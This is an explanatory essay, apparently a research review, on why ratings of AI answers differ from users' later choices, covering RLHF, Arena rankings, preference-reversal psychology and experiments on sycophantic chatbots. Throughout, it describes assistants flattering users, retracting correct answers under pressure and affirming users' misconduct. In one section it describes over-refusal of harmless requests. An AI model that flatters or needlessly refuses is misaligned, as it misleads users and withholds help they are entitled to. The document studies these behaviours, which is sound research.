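# When Raters Approve AI Behaviour They Would Not Choose for Themselves

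## How AI answers are rated, and what counts as choosing one

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human opinion. They show people several answers to a request, ask which is best, and adjust the assistant to produce more answers like the ones people prefer. The method relies on the assumption that people's ratings are a fair guide to what they want from an assistant they actually use. Researchers test that assumption by comparing ratings with what people later choose, act on and return to.

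Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for its opinion of her cover letter. It calls the letter compelling and suggests moving one comma, and she gives the reply five stars. A week later, when applying for a job she wants more, she sends a draft of her new letter to a former colleague known for harsh criticism of people's writing. The chatbot's company has a record of her rating but not of her decision to ask the colleague. There are several possible explanations for that decision. She may have enjoyed the chatbot's praise without believing it. She may have wanted encouragement the first time and criticism the second, in which case neither choice was a mistake. Or the first application may have failed, leading her to reconsider the chatbot's reply.

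*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case. In it, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. Each person had to get feedback from an AI model at least twice before submitting a final version. Some people got a model instructed to flatter, some got one instructed to put accuracy first, and some got the model as it normally behaves. In this study and a companion one on policy debates, the researchers kept people's ratings of the assistant separate from what people wrote or believed afterwards. The experiment has no counterpart to the former colleague, because each person worked with one assigned version and could not take the second email elsewhere.

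### Sycophancy and over-refusal

The reply to the cover letter is an example of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. A sycophantic assistant can also retract a correct answer when the user questions it. For example, a user doubts that 0.999... equals 1, and the assistant correctly explains that it does. The user then asks "are you sure?", and the assistant apologises and takes it back.

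The words "beyond what the facts or good advice warrant" matter because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three human preference datasets, graded taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A preference for agreeable answers is therefore weak evidence on its own that people like flattery.

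A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request, and over-refusal is declining a request the assistant could safely have met. For example, a parent might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, so they can store them apart, and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss toxic gases. Developers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counting how many it declines. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.34% in the company's consumer app and zero for the model without the app's instructions. Outright over-refusal is rare on this test, but Anthropic chose the requests and decided which of them were harmless. Users may disagree with those decisions, and may judge a request differently when it comes from a stranger than when it is their own.

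### Who rates, and whose request they judge

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI selected them with a screening test and gave them detailed instructions. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what a stranger wanted from the text alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could get this wrong. The instructions put helpfulness to the user first when contractors judged answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed the instructions could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders in training and evaluation.

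Other instructions ask for personal taste. The researcher Nathan Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told annotators to pick "whatever answer you personally find more useful". But the annotators did not choose the requests, so they were reporting personal preferences about answers to questions they didn't have themselves. Where a topic was unfamiliar, the instructions advised some light research.

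Human annotators still rate AI answers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Developers now also use AI models as judges, and Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

Study participants often judge answers to messages they wrote themselves about a problem a researcher set. People in the email experiment, for example, wrote their own drafts about headphones they had never ordered. Users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down in an app are judging an answer to a real request of their own, which they understand better than any annotator could. But these ratings come without reasons, and users who are busy or content may not press anything. Some apps show two answers side by side and ask the user to pick one.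 Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT so similar in content that the choice between them could provide little information.

Public comparison sites turn these side-by-side choices into a ranking. On Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It attracted voters by offering free use of the models, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, but it also means the visitor is choosing an answer rather than an assistant. The request may also be a riddle whose solution the visitor did not need.

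Arena converts the votes into Elo scores, the kind used in chess, in which only the difference between two scores matters. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, which IT之家 published in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and another Google model shared 18th place with 1490. On the standard Elo scale, a 37-point lead corresponds to winning about 55 votes in 100, so a slight majority of preferences can separate first place from 18th. A good deal depends on such margins for the companies, but almost nothing does for the voter. Every major AI lab uses the ranking, and Arena's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualized revenue by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

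### How ratings train an assistant

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI began with a language model that could continue text, and trained it on example answers written by contractors so that it would respond to requests. The model then produced between four and nine answers to the same request, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six winner-loser pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

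OpenAI used these pairs to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and scores the answer. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the alternatives. In the last step, the assistant answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for departing from the assistant's earlier behaviour limited how far training could change it to raise the scores. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved assistant's answers.

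No person read the answers in that last step before the reward model scored them. The reward model could apply any pattern in the contractors' rankings, intended or not, to requests the contractors had never seen. The winning answer in a pair is also only better than the other, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, for example on an eight-step scale. But Lambert notes that developers still reduce the reply to a winner and a loser when they train the reward model, which gives slight and strong preferences the same weight.

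Companies now combine several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

### What researchers measure

Ratings are one of six measures that recur in the research. Each captures something the others can miss and has its own sources of error.

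| Measure | What the person does | What it can reveal | What can distort it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Scores an answer, presses a thumb, or picks one of two answers | The immediate reaction to one particular answer | Flattery, length and formatting; the wording of the instructions; careless clicks that cost nothing |
| Intention to return | States that they would use the assistant again | An opinion of the assistant as a whole | Politeness; poor forecasts of one's own behaviour |
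| Consequential choice | Picks an assistant or answer and has to live with it | A preference that holds when a bad pick has a cost | Low stakes; a narrow set of options; too little experience of them |
| Return | Uses the same assistant again later | Whether the assistant keeps a place in the person's life | Habit, price, an employer's decision, lack of alternatives |
| Reliance | Follows the advice or keeps the code | Whether the person trusts the answer enough to act | No time or skill to check it; misplaced trust |
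| Delayed judgment | Rates the answer after using it or seeing what came of it | How the answer held up in practice | Luck, hindsight, faulty memory |

Experimenters often collect several of these measures at once. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of an answer and separately reported how much they trusted the model and whether they would use it again. All three measures record what participants said, and those who said they would return were making a prediction that may or may not match their later use.

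Return and reliance, by contrast, are forms of implicit feedback, which companies infer from users' behaviour without asking their opinion. Companies collect this feedback in A/B tests, where they randomly give users one of two versions of a product and compare what the users do. OpenAI looks at usage patterns in such tests alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side picks. Behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion, but it is no better a record of what people want. Ouyang and colleagues noted early on that a business building on a language model may want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, while its users may not want that.

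Delayed judgments are the scarcest of the six, because someone has to find the rater again at the right moment. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer soon after the conversation and again when an email on the same matter arrived. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell. But an email about a hotel booking is only weak evidence that the person acted on the chatbot's travel advice, and people had to reconstruct what they had asked and which parts of the reply they had used. The repeated questions may also have changed their opinions. One participant said the surveys had drawn attention to the chatbot's habit of affirming everything.

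### Three differences between a rating and a choice

If annotators favour cautious answers but users who receive such answers drift away to another assistant, the ratings are not necessarily misleading, because the two groups judge under different conditions. Unlike the annotators, the users made the requests themselves, had used the answers, and had a stake in how good they were. They were also different people. Any of these differences could produce the gap, and they call for different remedies.

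An annotator rating answers to someone else's request may misread what that person needed, or may apply a standard of caution that they would find irritating if the request were their own. Having people rate answers to their own requests would remove that problem, but they might then favour answers that agree with their opinions. Lambert reports an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether, for this reason, the person who writes a request should be kept from rating the answers. Separating the two roles is awkward in practice because a conversation of several turns needs someone to continue it.

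A rating can depend on when it is given, even if the rater, the request and the stakes stay the same. The woman with the cover letter might give the reply five stars on Monday and two on Friday, after a recruiter has told her that the letter was vague. Her taste may be the same, but she now knows something about the reply that she could not have learned by reading it more carefully on Monday.

An experimenter can also give a choice consequences without waiting to see how it turns out. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who had used a chatbot said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future task, and the experimenters carried out the choice for some of them. A participant who chose carelessly therefore risked having to use a chatbot they didn't want. Ratings and choices agreed in one comparison, where participants found the newer of two OpenAI models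 more useful and enjoyable and also asked for it more often.

When approval and choice differ, people may approve of something they would not choose, as with the cover letter, or they may choose or return to something they do not endorse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was picked by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. This does not show that they regretted their choice, and a person may reasonably want company more than advice. But a company that counted only returning users could mistake their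 pleasure at feeling understood for a judgment that the help was good.

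## Theories of why ratings and choices differ

The people who rate AI answers are often not the people who use them, but this cannot fully explain why ratings and choices differ, because one person can rank the same two options in opposite orders within an hour. Psychologists and economists recorded such reversals decades before chatbots, in studies of bets, job candidates and rented films. They attribute them to the format of the question, the delay between choosing and consuming, the lack of consequences, and impulses that people do not endorse. None of the classic studies involved AI, so their implications for AI answers are predictions that experiments may refute.

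### The method of asking

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. One student faced a risky bet with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and a safe bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400. He would lose 150 points if the risky bet failed and 100 if the safe one did. He chose the safe bet all three times. But when asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he settled on 550 points for the risky bet and 400 for the safe one. Both bets pay about 385 points on average, so either preference is defensible, but his choices favoured the safe bet and his prices favoured the risky one.

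He was typical. In the largest of the three experiments, 173 students chose between imaginary bets of this kind, did other work for about an hour, and then named selling prices. They priced the risky bet higher 83% of the time when they had chosen the safe one, but priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time when they had chosen the risky one. Carelessness alone cannot explain such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to account for the poor odds, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds.

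The study compared prices with choices. Its result does not imply that star ratings and choices will disagree, because ratings of attractiveness had behaved much like choices in earlier work by the same researchers. The mechanism, in which each question format draws attention to a different quality, does carry over to AI. Suppose one assistant is dependable and another is occasionally brilliant. People asked what monthly fee each is worth might start from the best thing it has done for them, while people asked which one they want for tomorrow's deadline might think of each one's failures.

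People's preferences can also reverse depending on whether they see two options together or only one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 a year against $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced one offered $26,800, and those who saw the one with better grades offered $32,700.

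The students knew what a good grade was, but few could tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw 10 beside it. Hsee hypothesised that qualities that are hard to judge in isolation count for little when people see one option and for more when they see two. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a direct test with 202 students and two CD players. One player held more discs and the other had less distortion, given as a percentage that most people could not interpret. Students who saw only one player offered more if it was the one that held more discs, while students who saw both offered more for the one with less distortion. The reversal disappeared when the researchers told students the range of distortion found in players on the market.

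A user reading a single AI answer can judge its warmth and tidiness and can tell whether it is a refusal, but is less likely to notice that it left out the two most important points. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a thumbs-up in an app will depend more on tone, and a vote between two answers on Arena more on thoroughness. Comparing answers is less likely to help users judge accuracy, since both answers can make the same mistake, and a reader who sees them disagree may still not know which is right.

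People sometimes rate a plainly worse option above a better one when they see each alone. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw the sets together. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), a conference abstract, reports on repeats of three of the 1998 studies with 403 people. The effect appeared in all three, though support for the side-by-side result was weaker. An AI answer with nine good suggestions and two silly ones may likewise score below an answer with only six of the good ones, even though a reader can easily ignore the silly ones.

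Most people use one assistant at a time, so side-by-side comparison may exaggerate how much a difference between answers matters to them. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two experiments on whether comparing options has this effect. In one, people imagined that they had written a book and that it had sold a certain number of copies. Those who compared 80 sales with 160, or 160 with 240, predicted a larger difference in happiness than was found between people who each considered only one figure. They did not exaggerate differences of kind in the same way, and FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed. If the finding extends to AI, an answer that is 20% more detailed could win most comparisons but make almost no difference to a user who never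 sees the shorter one. The difference between a refusal and an answer is one of kind, so comparison should exaggerate it less.

### Choosing for now and choosing for later

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) studied real choices of films and lottery tickets, made either all at once in advance or one at a time. It defined a vice as something with a small immediate reward and a large delayed cost, and a virtue as the opposite. People chose a lowbrow film more often when they would watch it straight away than when they would watch it on a later day. A blog post, *four weddings and discount rate* (2009), gives rough figures for this kind of effect, from memory of a talk. About 60% of participants chose the lowbrow film for that night, and the proportions were roughly reversed for a film a week away. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) found the same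 pattern with snacks, as people chose far more unhealthy ones to eat immediately than when choosing in advance.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the conflict outside the laboratory, using four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Customers kept a list of films they wanted, held three at a time, and paid no late fees. They were therefore choosing for the future when they added a film to the list and for the present when they picked a disc to play. To score the films, 145 volunteers rated how much each was something one should watch and how much it was something one wants to watch. The researchers used features such as genre and age to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue.

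The same customer kept "should" films slightly longer, by about 2% for each standard deviation on the scale. The model's estimated holding time for *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, was a day and a half longer than for *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers who had two films out returned the later one first in 13.3% of cases when the earlier film was the worthier of the two, and in 11.3% when it was not. The company recorded when discs came back but could not tell whether anyone had watched them. A person might also keep a documentary longer for good reasons, such as waiting for a free evening. Milkman and colleagues argue against this because the gap shrank as customers gained experience, which it should not have done if the delay suited them. The customers may have learned to watch their documentaries sooner, or to order only those they would watch.

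For AI, the theory predicts that ratings and choices can differ in either direction, depending on when people give the rating. In September, a student may approve of an assistant that gives hints and withholds solutions, but use a different one late at night when an assignment is due. The rating then reflects the student's long-term aims, and the choice reflects an immediate need. Flattery can reverse this pattern. A user may give five stars to an assistant that praises their cover letter because the praise is pleasant at the time, then turn to a harsh critic later because of a long-term aim. Researchers therefore can't assume that ratings in general reflect considered opinion and that behaviour reflects impulse. If the film customers are a guide, both kinds of gap should be larger among new users than among experienced ones.

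### Answers without consequences

Raters usually have no use for the answers they compare. Economists met the same difficulty when they asked people what they would pay for things that have no market price, such as cleaner rivers. The amount people say they would pay tends to be larger than the amount they actually pay, a difference called hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 28 studies that obtained both amounts by the same method. Across 83 comparisons, the median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. At that ratio, a person who would pay $10 would say $13.50. In some studies the gap was far larger.

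This kind of exaggeration doesn't necessarily make a ranking wrong. If raters overstate the value of every answer by 35%, the best answer still comes first. The order changes only if the lack of consequences raises ratings for some qualities more than others. This is most likely for qualities that burden users but not raters. For example, a rater can approve of three paragraphs of warnings without having to read past them every day, as a user would. (A later section discusses approval of caution on other people's behalf.) The theory also predicts that raters will overstate how often they would return to an assistant, because they can say they would return without spending the time to do it.

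Real stakes do not remove every inconsistency. In their final experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 students play the bets on a roulette wheel for money. They explained the task to each student individually, let each reconsider every choice and price, and used a selling procedure in which honest prices were the best strategy. Students who had chosen the safe bet still priced the risky one higher 56% of the time. That is well below the 83% of the first experiment, but careful instruction and repetition could have caused the drop as easily as the money. The figure was also lower, at 51%, in another experiment that used imaginary bets and buying prices instead of selling prices. An AI company that made its raters' choices binding might therefore remove some careless answers but leave the effects of the question format in place.

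### When more use means less benefit

If ratings depend so much on the conditions under which people are asked, a company may prefer to observe what people do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how relying on behaviour can fail even when the company cares only about its users' welfare. It compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

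In the model, a user looks at items such as posts or videos one after another. Two "selves" share control of the user. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and it takes into account the time the impulsive self is likely to waste. Four quantities determine what happens:

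- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested, and each item brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for *p*/(1 − *p*) further items on average. Those items bring no value, and each costs the user *W* in lost time. Adding the phases gives the average benefit and length of a visit:

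Benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The second term lengthens the visit and lowers the benefit. Suppose an item is worth 3, the time it takes is worth 1, and *q* is 0.8. The reflective self wants five items on average and gains 2 from each, for a total of 10. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its items more moreish and changes nothing else.

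| Moreishness (*p*) | Average length of a visit | Average benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 items | 1 |
| Above about 0.91 | No visit | 0 |

A company that tracked only visit length would see steady improvement from the first row to the third. If it kept going, it would end up just short of the point at which the user quits, where visits last 15 items and are worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the version that maximises use brings the user no net benefit. Past that point the user leaves abruptly, with no earlier warning in the company's data.

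Longer visits can also mean that the user benefits more. If *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 with no impulsive pull, the average visit grows to ten items, with a benefit of 20. If *q* stays at 0.8 and *p* rises to about 0.83, the average visit is also ten items, but the benefit is 5. The company cannot distinguish the two cases by average visit length. Moreishness is not always harmful, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If the value of an item in this example rose steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* went from 0 to 1, the user would benefit most at a *p* of about 0.55.

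Kleinberg and colleagues also show that content that maximises use can differ from content that maximises benefit in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can hold the user's genuine interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Chatbots could produce both effects. A reply that ends by offering one more intriguing fact would raise *p*, and an assistant that spread one answer over six replies would keep a user's interest without adding anything. The model fits chatbots less well in one respect, because having to type the next request gives a person a moment to stop, which an endless feed does not.

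The model describes what could happen, without data on how often it does. It assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them and leaves out habits that strengthen with use. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so returning is a better sign of benefit than staying, though it shows only that the expected benefit is not negative. Even that inference is weaker if people open an app without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding surveys, for example asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing their answers with how long they stayed.

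### Which measure should have authority

That suggestion assumes that the survey answer is closer to the truth than the behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this premise, treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Others could start from a different premise. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that experiments on single and side-by-side judgment do not settle whether either kind of judgment is reliable.

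The best argument for ratings is that they concern the answer itself. A user may return to an assistant because an employer pays for it, and a record of that user's visits can't show which replies were padded or rude. Raters can also compare answers that a user would never see together, and the hiring experiment suggests that such comparisons can reveal important qualities that people otherwise miss. It seems wrong for an employer who needs KY programs to ignore the 60 extra ones just because they are hard to appreciate without a comparison.

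Defenders of choice can reply that the chooser knows what the answer is for and suffers if it is wrong. Relying on choices also means that companies don't have to decide which of a person's wishes are real, a power they could easily abuse. An assistant that lectured its users and blamed weakness of will when they left would be intolerable. But the roulette experiment poses a problem for this view, because the students' choices and prices both had consequences and still conflicted.

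An advantage of reflective judgment is that a person who learns that their rating and their choice conflict can ask why, and correct whichever was the mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with 11 of the students whose answers had reversed. If a student would not change anything, they explained how a trader could exploit the inconsistency. For example, the student who priced the risky bet at 550 points and the safe one at 400 would buy the risky bet from the trader for 550, exchange it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and he should be willing to start again. Six of the 11 changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the trader.

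Nine participants gave way, while the other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. The nine may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have been tired of arguing with an experimenter whose comments became increasingly directive. Reflection also biases people towards choices they don't follow through on, such as a documentary they then leave unwatched for a fortnight. There is more reason to trust a reflective answer when the person has learned something since the first one, for instance that the cover letter they praised got no interviews, than when only the time of day has changed. A student who wants hints in September and solutions at midnight may understand both wishes, and the company cannot decide which to serve by measuring them better.

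## Experiments on flattering assistants

People can enjoy flattery without wanting an assistant that flatters them. Since December 2025, five research teams have published experiments that bear on whether this happens with AI. In four, people responded better to the warmer or more agreeable assistant and were more inclined to seek out such assistants afterwards. In the fifth, the only one in which people's choice of assistant could take effect, they slightly preferred the less flattering version. This difference may come from what was compared rather than from the choice being real, because the fifth team tested a very flattering chatbot against one that was already fairly flattering.

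### Approval after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, describes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In all four disputes, the readers had voted against the poster, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

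The table shows the estimated effect of getting the flattering version instead of the disapproving one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| What participants reported | Imagined quarrel, tone of reply also varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, supposed writer also varied (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
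| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People's ratings agreed with their intentions. They thought the flattering reply was better, trusted its source more and were more inclined to come back, by 13% in the real quarrels. A company that collected all four measures of approval would see no problem in them. But the last two rows show that the same people had become surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

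Whether this harmed anyone depends on who was in the wrong. Reddit readers had already judged that for the imagined disputes. But nobody heard the other side of the real quarrels, and some of the 800 people presumably had nothing to apologise for. The experiment with real quarrels also found the smallest effect on willingness to make amends, at half a point. So although it was the most realistic of the three experiments, it is the hardest to interpret as evidence of harm.

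Participants seem to have believed the flattery, not just enjoyed it. They often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A person who mistakes agreement for impartial judgement has no reason to seek advice elsewhere.

The researchers also told some participants that a human had written the reply, though AI had written all of them. People rated replies labelled as human 0.64 points higher for quality than those labelled as AI, and were 0.67 points more inclined to return to the writer. But the human label did not increase the reply's influence on their view of the quarrel. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that the reader has resisted the advice.

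The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and included no neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often took an attempt at neutrality as quiet approval. The effects in the table could therefore come from people's pleasure at being told they were right, their annoyance at being told they were wrong, or both.

The article's most quoted figure is that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The breakdown indicates that this means 49 percentage points, not a ratio of roughly three affirmations to every two by humans. On ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher, which would put it at about 87%. On Reddit posts that readers had condemned, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time and the human rate was zero, so a percentage increase cannot be calculated.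 On descriptions of harmful acts, the models' rate was 47%, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. The 48-point gap on ordinary advice is the most informative of the three, because the human rate of zero on the Reddit posts resulted from how the researchers selected them.

Unlike the *Science* experiments, Hall and Hart's experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* (2026) included an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions for comparison. Jason Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a post on a Korean blog that discloses that it uses AI in writing. Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or the ordinary one, which was a popular model. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed talking to it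 more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, wrote more and explained their thinking more fully.

Lee gives the direction of these results but not their size. They still show that two ratings of the same conversation can favour different assistants, since rating enjoyment would reward validation while rating learning would reward challenge. Neither rating establishes which conversation did more good. Feeling that one has learned something is also an opinion, and people who are challenged may write more because they are defending themselves.

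People liked and enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as the validating one, and they engaged about as deeply with the problem. If ordinary chatbots already provide most of the validation people enjoy, making them more flattering would add little to that enjoyment.

### Three weeks of advice and a pick of three

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes an experiment that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. GPT-4o tends to agree with users even without being prompted to, so the researchers ran the neutral assistant's replies through the model again to remove validating phrases. Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which people might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship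 or neglecting their sleep, because uncritical support could do harm in those cases.

The sycophantic assistant was more popular than the challenging one, and also more popular than the neutral one. People found its conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on its advice. The gap between how inclined people were to consult friends and family and how inclined they were to consult the assistant was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, with the sycophantic assistant. It also made people more certain of their views than the challenging assistant did, but the difference in certainty between it and the neutral assistant was not statistically significant.

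That detail matters for interpreting the quarrels, where sycophantic replies were compared with disapproving ones. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the team found that one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other party more, or make them worse at taking that party's perspective, than one with a neutral assistant. This doesn't contradict the *Science* result, because blaming someone else is different from believing oneself to be right. But it suggests that some of the large effect on people's confidence in their own case came from the disapproving replies lowering that confidence.

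People liked the sycophantic assistant, but it did not measurably improve the rest of their lives. Compared with the neutral group, its users did not feel better understood by other people or become more open to the possibility of being wrong. They spent as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with that time, rating it 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70. The difference was a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the finding should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

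The same team ran the experiment in which 54.6% of 500 people picked the sycophantic assistant over a neutral and a challenging one. Each person described a personal situation, exchanged three messages with each of "Model A", "Model B" and "Model C", and named the one they would most want to continue talking to. The order of the assistants made no difference. The published procedure describes no further conversation with the chosen assistant, so someone who picked carelessly would have lost nothing. That makes the result closer to a rating than to a consequential choice.

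People who picked the sycophantic assistant tended to mention ease of conversation as well as feeling understood. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In another part of the project, 228 people had rated how much they would value different kinds of support from an AI or someone close to them. They valued emotional support far more from the person (by 0.77 standard deviations) and practical information about equally from both. A company that relied on such a survey might build an assistant that concentrated on information, then find that most people preferred one that made them feel understood. The two findings are compatible, since a person can want sympathy mainly from friends and still enjoy it from a chatbot.

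### Liking an assistant less and missing it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, though the two normally go together. A smoker may enjoy each cigarette less than the last and still crave the next one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting also separate when people talk to an assistant that tries to befriend them.

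The researchers used an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and controlled its friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal activity as it processes text. Adding the full vector made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and express a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers could also add or subtract half the vector, which gave them five versions, from −1 to +1, with the unaltered model at 0. Unlike a written instruction, the setting held when users asked the model to change its manner.

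Sycophancy rose with this kind of friendliness, though the two are distinct. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than participants encountered. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

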